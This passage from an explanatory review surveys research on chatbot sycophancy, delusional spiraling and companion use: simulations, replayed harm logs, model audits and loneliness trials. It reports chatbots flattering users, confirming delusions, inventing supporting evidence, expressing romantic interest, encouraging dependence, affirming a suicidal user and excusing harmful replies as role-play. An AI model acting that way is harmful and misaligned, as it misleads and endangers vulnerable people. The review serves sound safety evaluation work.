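| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

If the chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not the code was real, the ratio of the two chances is 1. Its replies are then no evidence that the code is real, so his belief should stay at 1 percent however many he receives.

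He could also make a mistake by counting the same evidence repeatedly. If the first reply did justify doubling his odds but the other nine only restated it, he should stop at 2 percent. Chatbots often restate ideas this way, as the chat logs showed.

Small misjudgements add up over a long conversation. If a user raises the odds he gives a false belief by only 10 percent after each reply that contains no real evidence, 100 replies will take his confidence in it from 1 percent to more than 99 percent. Real people don't calculate like this, and some grow suspicious of constant praise, so the example shows how the mechanism works but doesn't predict how fast anyone's beliefs will change.

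### Why even a rational user can go wrong

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She is trying to decide whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. The claim is true, but she starts out giving it a 50 percent chance. In each round she states an opinion, picking a side at random with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of favouring the truth, and reports one of them.

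An impartial chatbot picks evidence at random and reports it accurately, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, making up evidence if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial. For each level of sycophancy, the researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of a false claim.

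This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic, because the first opinion she stated determined which way she went. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was clearly higher than with the impartial chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot supported whatever opinion she had stated last, which made her more likely to state it again, even though the chatbot had no aim of persuading her.

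Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. At least one of the two pieces of evidence favours the falsehood 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a user who voices the falsehood to an always sycophantic chatbot hears true evidence for it 64 percent of the time instead of 40 percent. The simulation's settings imply that once she is more than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood, she will on average hear more evidence for it than against it. Three misleading replies in a row at the start are enough to make her that sure.

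Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that chatbots may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic hers is. She ended up with false beliefs far less often than a user unaware of sycophancy. But when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, she still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, she noticed the sycophancy more easily and discounted it.

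The remaining risk for this informed user is small, because probability theory limits how often a source can mislead someone whose assumptions about it are correct. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can become 99 percent sure of the falsehood in at most about 1 percent of conversations. Even that rate could affect many people at ChatGPT's scale, but the result for the user who trusts the chatbot to be impartial is more striking. The simulation covers only belief, leaving out the sleep loss, mania and loneliness that feature in many of the reported cases.

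### The same delusion with and without a history

Early tests of real chatbots used short scripts. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripts of 12 turns each. Midway through each script, the user begins to voice delusional ideas, then grows surer of them and treats the chatbot as their only confidant. The researchers scored whether each model confirmed the delusion, assisted with harmful plans and directed the user to help. Many models confirmed delusions. Those models are now old, but later researchers have reused the scores.

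In a 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested how chatbots reply to single messages. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbots in this study were far more likely to reply inappropriately when a message was delusional. But single-message tests can't show what happens after weeks of conversation.

Nicholls and colleagues addressed this by giving five models the same long history. One researcher had held a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5 while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then sent the five models test messages with no history, with the first 50 turns, or with all 116. In one message Lee declares his love for the chatbot, and in another he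 proposes to stop his medication. People scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risk, such as confirming or adding to the delusion, and from 0 to 3 for safety, such as questioning the delusion or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

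A longer history made GPT-4o and Gemini more dangerous, while Grok was already risky without any. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. When Lee spoke of suicide as shedding a chrysalis, GPT-4o described his feeling as "the threshold of a new beginning". Gemini objected to suicide but accepted Lee's delusion about the simulation, telling him that he would "go offline". That objection would no longer apply if he decided that the simulation worked differently.

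The two safer models did better with some history than with none. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns. It treated Lee's earlier statements as warning signs and apologised for replies that had encouraged him, although another model had written them. Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history.

Warmer replies didn't tend to be riskier. Claude's replies with the full history were the warmest in the study, while GPT-4o's were the least warm overall. This suggests that a companion chatbot can express care without endorsing a false belief, though its affection could still encourage dependence.

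The study used one fictional man, Lee, and usually one reply per test message, so small differences between models mean little. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises it for leaving out delusions about AI itself. That is only partly fair because, although Lee's main delusion was about the simulation, several test messages concerned the chatbot's consciousness or its bond with him.

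### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fictional user with excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had reported harm. It gave 16 models 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long. Each model wrote a new reply to every user message, but the excerpt then continued with the original chatbot's reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each new reply showed a given behaviour.

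| Source of replies | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
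| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

The researchers picked the excerpts for each column because the original chatbot had shown that behaviour, so the percentages are far higher than in ordinary use. For delusions and romantic interest, this selection also makes the original chatbots look worse than any rerun. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, endorsed delusions less than half as often when rerun. Comparing the rerun GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 is therefore the fairer measure of progress, and it shows a fall in endorsed delusions from 36.7 to 1.2 percent.

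Romantic replies fell less, from 50 to 21.1 percent. Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but expressed romantic interest just as often. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions, but it also rarely discouraged self-harm, so a model can do well on one behaviour and still be unsafe.

Letting a model reason before it answered made little difference. The larger Qwen model's reasoning sometimes justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. Nicholls and colleagues saw something similar in Grok, which sometimes noted that a user seemed to be role-playing but never checked. This is a particular problem for companion products that offer role-play, because the same words could come from someone enjoying a story or from someone who believes it.

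When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages in front of the excerpts, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. They also estimated the effect of conversation length separately from the effect of how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. An extra 100 messages raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the share of relationship-building replies, such as claims of a unique connection, by about 6. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on help with harmful acts.

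The comparisons differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with GPT-5.2's improvement after 50 turns. Nicholls and colleagues started with an isolated message, so the added history gave a cautious model its first clear signs that something was wrong. Most of the DelusionEval excerpts already contained such signs, and the extra messages mainly added more of them. A good model may recognise a problem more easily with some history but respond less well with a great deal of it. Claude's small decline between 50 and 116 turns would fit that explanation, but nobody has tested one model across the whole range.

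### Distress inside a delusion

A chatbot that handles distress well can fail when the user is also delusional. Aquilina and colleagues tested this with 4,200 simulated conversations of 16 turns each. They created 30 simulated users from features of 40 reported cases, with delusions about emotional dependence on an AI, a conscious or godlike AI, or a spiritual mission. Each user had two versions with the same growing distress, one with the delusion and one without.

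GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5 percent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and three smaller open-weight models did so in 53 to 61 percent. In the final phase, when users spoke of harming themselves or others, OLMo-3-7B, one of the three smaller models, recommended outside help in 37.2 percent of replies to users without a delusion but only 8.3 percent of replies to users with one.

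The failing models could recognise the distress, and rated it about as high in both versions when the researchers asked them to assess it. They went wrong by accepting the delusion as the starting point for comforting the user. A user who thinks that only the AI loves her, and that dying would unite them, needs sympathy for her despair but not agreement about the union. Scripts about spiritual delusions, rather than emotional dependence, led to the most validation and the most encouragement of harm.

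Telling the weaker models to assess distress before replying didn't solve the problem. They confirmed delusions less often when told to look for them and then plan a suitable response, but OLMo missed 80 percent of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 percent of the messages that showed only distress. *AI Psychosis* (2026) similarly reports that delusional language escalated substantially less when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score of that language.

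### An audit across several mental health problems

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined more than delusions in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (*Nature Medicine*). They had a language model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, which involves fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance. Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as relying emotionally on the chatbot or getting help with a risky plan. The researchers tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations of up to ten turns, and a second model rated how concerning the replies were on a scale from 1 to 10.

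Replies were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania. They became more concerning as conversations went on, and this happened earlier and more sharply when users sought dependence or wanted the chatbot to glorify their distress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a mean score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

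Length alone may not explain the rise over time, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure and their later messages could also have been harder to answer well. The test conversations were also limited to ten turns. GPT-5 came second here, yet an early ChatGPT version of GPT-5 helped to write Lee's 116-turn delusion. The two versions may have differed, but a short audit would probably have missed much of what happened in that conversation.

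The audit also tested whether correcting one bad reply improves the ones that follow. The researchers took conversations at the first seriously concerning reply, replaced it with a calmer one, and let both versions continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning in the corrected version for at least five turns. This is causal evidence that a chatbot's bad reply makes its next ones worse, whereas the chat logs provided only suggestive evidence. If developers catch one bad reply early, they could prevent several more.

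### Scores from the companies

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers the October 2025 update of ChatGPT's default model. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, the updated model met OpenAI's standards on emotional reliance 97 percent of the time, up from 50 percent, and on self-harm and suicide 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent.

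In the system card's tests, a language model grades the replies, and a reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as content that encourages unhealthy dependence. A reply could pass and still be unhelpful. Higher scores on a fixed set of prompts are evidence of progress on those prompts, but a company can train a model to do well on its own test, even unintentionally.

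OpenAI ran its mental health tests for the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the model that way. Reasoning had little effect on the DelusionEval results, so this choice probably matters less than the length of the test conversations.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model encouraged delusions markedly less often than the previous generation did. Nicholls and colleagues note this finding, and their own results for the model support it. But the later Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions in 12.3 percent of its replies to the DelusionEval excerpts, so a good result in one test may not hold in another.

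### Simulated users and automated graders

A simulated user can write realistic messages without reacting as a patient would. In the *Nature Medicine* audit, 27 clinicians rated the exchanges as broadly realistic, but they were judging how the text read. A real person might drop an idea after one firm objection, or take the objection as proof of a conspiracy and open a different chatbot. Replayed logs contain real users' messages, but those messages stay the same whatever the new model writes. Neither method can measure whether a better reply would have changed the person's belief.

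Most of these tests also send messages directly to the model instead of using the app. This leaves out the app's memory, hidden instructions and safety filters, which could make replies better or worse. Moore and colleagues suggest that these differences may partly explain why the original GPT-4o conversations were so much worse than the rerun. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two methods in 56 conversations of 20 turns, and notes that researchers almost never test the apps people use.

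Automated graders make it practical to judge thousands of replies, but their accuracy varies. In *Lost in Delusion*, the grader's ratings matched people's well on safety and much less well on empathy. In the audit, the correlation between the grader's ratings and a clinician's was only 0.49, but between two clinicians it was even lower, at 0.41. The disagreement therefore reflects the difficulty of the judgement as well as the grader's errors.

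A chatbot's score can also depend on which models run the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 when Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 itself, played the users and did the grading, and 1.9 when GPT-5 did both. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that using related models did not explain Claude's lead, because 1.9 is still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02. But that 3.02 came from the Claude-run audit, so a fair comparison would need GPT-5 to audit the other chatbots as well.

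## What randomised trials show

A 15-minute chat with a friendly chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a while. Trials lasting two to four weeks have not found that this relief lasts. In the largest of them, with more than 12,000 French adults, people who talked to a chatbot about personal matters every day ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to use a particular chatbot or none. If the trial is large enough, the groups start out similar in characteristics such as loneliness and illness.

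### Relief within minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had online workers spend 15 minutes in one of several ways and rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| 15 minutes of | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a companion chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
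| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot and a conversation with a stranger each lowered loneliness by about seven points, but the groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed a real difference of five or six points between the two. People assigned to "doing nothing" sat alone without a phone, which made them lonelier, so any other activity would look better by comparison. The researchers analysed only 227 of the 601 people they recruited, mainly because many failed a comprehension question, but the results were similar when they included those people.

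A larger experiment tested whether the companion persona matters by giving each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model, GPT-4. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points in 15 minutes and a formal assistant by 2.1. A chatbot that could only convert units, do sums and correct grammar made no difference. The gap between the companion and the assistant was 0.38 standard deviations, which falls between what researchers conventionally call a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). People also felt far more "heard" by the companion, rating it 71 out of 100 against 25 for the assistant. Since the model was the same, the instructions that made the companion warm must have produced most of the relief.

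People who rate their loneliness just before meeting a "companion" may guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a version in which 713 people rated their loneliness only afterwards. Companion users scored 25.6 for loneliness, and users of the very limited chatbot scored 36.9. This makes guessing a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people still knew what kind of chatbot they had used.

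In the longest of these experiments, 314 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only rated their loneliness once a day. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations, but the relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. Before their chats, the chatbot users were about as lonely as the people without a chatbot, or slightly lonelier. The group without a chatbot scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among the chatbot users. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23 percent, against 14 percent), but correcting for this did not change the results.

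In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers describe their result as a reduction in "momentary feelings of loneliness". That description is fair, and even a reduction that lasts only an evening may be worthwhile.

### Two to four weeks of daily chats

Every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia (UBC) either texted a fellow first-year student they did not know, chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another student were less lonely on day 15 than at the start. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those students and by about 2 percent in each of the other two groups.

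Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects the missing element with Sam was the chance to give support as well as receive it. Students did reciprocate more often when texting a person. A simpler possibility is that another first-year student can become a friend they see in person. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. As UBC Psychology points out, it also doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier, since the chatbot did no worse than the journal.

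In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company or support after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

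Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of 65 people from the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 who had kept playing word games. So three weeks of daily use did not create a habit in most people who had not sought out a companion app. Guingrich and Graziano also compared the more vulnerable Replika users with the rest. The vulnerable users had more mental health problems, more loneliness and lower self-esteem. The two groups reported similar effects on their social lives, but the vulnerable group had only 31 people.

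The French trial was large enough to detect much smaller effects. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half continued as usual. The people asked to chat became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the others, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample size as 12,365 and adds that the chatbot group spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

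The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and with so many participants even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. According to the researchers' advance plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), a final sample of 8,000 would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. An effect that small would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd. One person would barely notice that change, but it could matter across millions of users. It is a different kind of harm from the breakdowns in the case reports.

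It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the chatbot. Participants were told to talk about their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns every day for four weeks, and Fréget and colleagues had listed rumination, or dwelling on problems without resolving them, as one way this could backfire. A man who goes over his marriage every evening might feel worse whether he does it with ChatGPT or in a diary. The trial had no diary group, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of rumination. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a chatbot may reinforce a grievance and leave someone less inclined to call a friend or go out to dinner. That would fit the increase in dinners eaten alone, since a short chat is unlikely to take up enough time to cause it.

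### The MIT and OpenAI trial, and why amount of use is misleading

The most widely reported trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a conversation topic (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

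The current abstract, under the slightly different title *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that no assigned condition, whether type of voice or topic, significantly affected these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The abstract of the March 2025 version instead reported that voice chatbots "initially appeared beneficial" compared with text, and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness while tending to lower dependence. These results came from an analysis that controlled for daily use, which can bias the comparison because the assigned condition changed how much people chatted. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2.

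Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text shows whether voice helps, without holding daily use constant. Holding daily use constant can bias the comparison. If voice makes most people chat for longer, someone who chats for six minutes a day may be an ordinary voice user but would be an unusually keen text user. If keen users also tend to be lonelier for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, text will look worse than voice among people with equal use, even if the two have the same effect.

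The link between heavy use and loneliness attracted the most press attention. The Star's *Generative AI* (2025), for example, described a randomised clinical trial and reported that loneliness and dependency rise with the number of interactions. But the researchers did not randomise how long people chatted beyond the five-minute minimum, so the trial is no stronger evidence that heavy use causes loneliness than a survey that follows people for a month. Readers could easily conclude that the trial had proved causation, especially as a heading in the paper states that daily use "impacts" loneliness.

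Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. For example, two women might begin equally lonely. In the second week, one separates from her partner, starts talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes every evening, and ends the month lonelier than the other. The chatbot may have made her loneliness worse, or it may have kept it from getting even worse. In either case, she would appear in the data as a heavy user who became lonelier. To find out which happened, researchers would have to assign some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

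The associations were also small. The coefficients for daily use were 0.03 on a 1-to-4 scale of loneliness and 0.10 on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence. Even the heaviest user chatted for only 27.7 minutes a day, and the average participant for 5.3. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks. Because everyone used a chatbot, either change could have been due to the season.

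### Chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

The trials so far mostly tested whether using a chatbot affects people. A UK AI Security Institute study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens when a chatbot is made to act more like a friend. The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's model Llama 3.1 that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They made five versions of the chatbot by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern. The warmest expressed emotions, joked, talked about its supposed experiences and showed an interest in the user's life, while the coldest avoided all of this.

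The 2,028 participants were the same British adults the institute had surveyed beforehand about their emotional use of AI. Each talked to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional or political topics, and to use a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

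| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Reliance on the chatbot between sessions | +2.7 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (range −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations (range −0.02 to 0.10) |

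The warmer chatbots made people more attached but not measurably better or worse off. The uncertainty ranges are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects on health over the month. These results are the best evidence so far that companion features cause attachment, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot version.

The appeal of the warmer versions also faded. People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which a person can want something more while enjoying it less. They found this pattern in 23 percent of participants, and estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding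 one, one additional person will develop it. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate is one in 11.

The researchers produced those estimates by sorting everyone into four groups by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down, so someone whose ratings barely moved could presumably count as wanting the chatbot more and liking it less. No clinician assessed anyone, and the estimates are not rates of dependence. A five-week experiment by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Chandra and colleagues who simulated a rational user, had a similar result. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, 89 people who used chatbots for social and emotional conversations became more attached to them than 60 people who used AI as normal, but not more dependent.

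Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, half the maximum, and people liked the warmest version less. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that level. Memory had hardly any effect on attachment or health, although people clearly noticed it. This is surprising because psychiatrists worry about memory, but the trial lasted a month, and memory may matter more for someone who has developed an unusual belief over several months.

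After a month, users of the warmer versions were also 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI is conscious. People who had only one conversation showed no such effect. Torous lists belief in a chatbot's sentience among possible risk factors for psychosis. However, the trial found only a small average shift in survey answers. Most people still thought that AI is not conscious, and no delusions were reported.

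Talking about emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The difference is in the same direction as the French result and is about the smallest that the French trial was designed to detect. Kirk and colleagues think that the emotional conversations did no harm and that the political ones were beneficial, because people who talked about their feelings had about the same emotional health as 1,506 others who had only one conversation. People were not randomly assigned to that comparison group, so this part of the evidence is weaker.

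### Sycophancy and the willingness to apologise

A chatbot can affect people's relationships even if they don't become attached to it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as a quarrel with a friend, and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

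On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those in the comparison condition. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects there were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points on being right and 1 to 1.5 points on willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent in the comparison condition. That is a large difference for such a short exchange, but nobody checked whether any real quarrel lasted longer.

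Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. Warm, human-like replies influenced people's judgement no more than neutral, machine-like replies with the same message. In an experiment the team added after the 2025 preprint, telling people that a human had written the reply also made no difference. So a kind companion may avoid this harm if it is willing to disagree, but an assistant that always agrees would not avoid it by being cold.

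The trial had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the sycophantic chatbot making people less willing to apologise and how much from the disapproving one making them more willing. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement. The "dependence" in the paper's title is weaker than emotional dependence in the clinical sense. It means that people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. People preferred the version that served them worse, as they did in the thumbs-up ratings that misled OpenAI.

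If these effects persist, they could help to explain the French result. A woman whose chatbot tells her every evening that her sister was wrong may be slower to make up with her sister and eat alone more often. But the French researchers did not see the participants' conversations, so nobody knows whether the chatbots sided with them.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Loneliness |
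|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one chat | 227 | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Fell about as much as with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | 676 | 1 week | One rating a day | Lower just after each chat |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Texting a student or keeping a journal | Fell no more than with a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
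| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Usual behaviour | Rose |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the chatbot | No significant difference |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from when the researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues measured it straight after a chat, while the UBC team measured it a day after two weeks of chats. A person can feel better after every conversation and still be just as lonely at the end of the month. Consistent with this, the UBC students were in a better mood after chatting, and Kirk and colleagues measured a small lift in mood right after conversations.

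The comparison matters as much as the timing. Chatbots did better than 15 minutes of having to sit idle, but worse than two weeks of daily texting with a fellow student. For someone deciding how to spend an evening, the right comparison is whatever they would otherwise do. The UBC result is a reason to call a friend rather than use a chatbot. For someone who would otherwise scroll through videos alone, the trials give little reason to expect either a lasting benefit or much harm from using a chatbot instead.

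Every group in the MIT and UK trials used a chatbot, so comparing the groups can't reveal an effect that all the versions share. Those trials could have found no difference between their groups even if chatbot use in general made people slightly lonelier, so their results don't contradict the French result. The null result for Replika doesn't contradict it either, because a trial with 155 people would almost certainly have missed an effect of the size that the French trial was designed to find.

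Most participants were also paid volunteers who had not been looking for a companion. In the MIT trial, 71.5 percent had never used a companion chatbot. People who seek one out may benefit more, because they want it and can stop when it no longer helps, or they may be more easily hurt. The UBC trial's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, thinks chatbots could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but gives no comparison group. A fall in loneliness alone is weak evidence that a chatbot helped, because loneliness also fell among people in the week-long experiment who only rated it each day.

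### What the trials did not test

None of these trials measured psychosis, and even the French one was too small and too short to detect such a rare harm. A participant who became psychotic might also have not completed the final questionnaire and been counted as a dropout.

The longest of these experiments lasted five weeks, and participants usually chatted for 5 to 20 minutes a day. By contrast, the 19 harmed users whose logs Moore and colleagues analysed had exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages each. The trials therefore provide evidence about brief daily use, but little about the effects of talking to the same companion for hours every night, or of doing so for years.

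None of these trials tested romantic or erotic features. The friendly companion that De Freitas and colleagues used in their week-long experiment could not take part in erotic role-play, because the software replaced explicit messages with "[Harmful content]" before the model saw them. Some of the people assigned to Replika may have flirted with it, since they could talk about whatever they liked, but they were not randomly assigned to do so. The trials also did not isolate the effect of unprompted messages. The companion in the week-long experiment wrote to people who had been silent for two minutes, but it did this for everyone who chatted with it, so the experiment can't show whether such messages keep people talking or make it harder for them to leave.

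## Surveys that relate companion use to wellbeing

People who feel isolated tend to use chatbots more in the following months, and heavier users tend to feel more isolated later. These findings come from surveys of people who chose how much to chat. Researchers followed some of them for a year, much longer than any of the trials lasted. But people who choose to chat a lot also differ from other people in many ways, and those differences could explain much of the link.

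### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. In total, 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, participants reported how emotionally isolated they had felt over the past four months and how often they had used chatbots for social purposes. Between 26 and 30 percent reported some social use, but this included asking for advice on life decisions, so it covers more than companionship.

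People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, and more use predicted greater isolation four months later. Folk and Dunn repeated the analysis with a broader measure of social connection instead of the single question about isolation. People who felt less connected still used chatbots more later on, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

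The study's abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she would expect the changes to be "relatively subtle". The participants' average social use did not change significantly over the year. If isolation and chatting each greatly increased the other, average use should have risen. Any such cycle is therefore probably weak, or many people drop out of it.

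### How repeated surveys separate the two directions

Repeated surveys add the order in time that a one-off survey lacks. In its simplest form, the analysis uses two equations:

isolation now = *a*₁ × isolation four months ago + *b*₁ × chatbot use four months ago + other factors

chatbot use now = *a*₂ × chatbot use four months ago + *b*₂ × isolation four months ago + other factors

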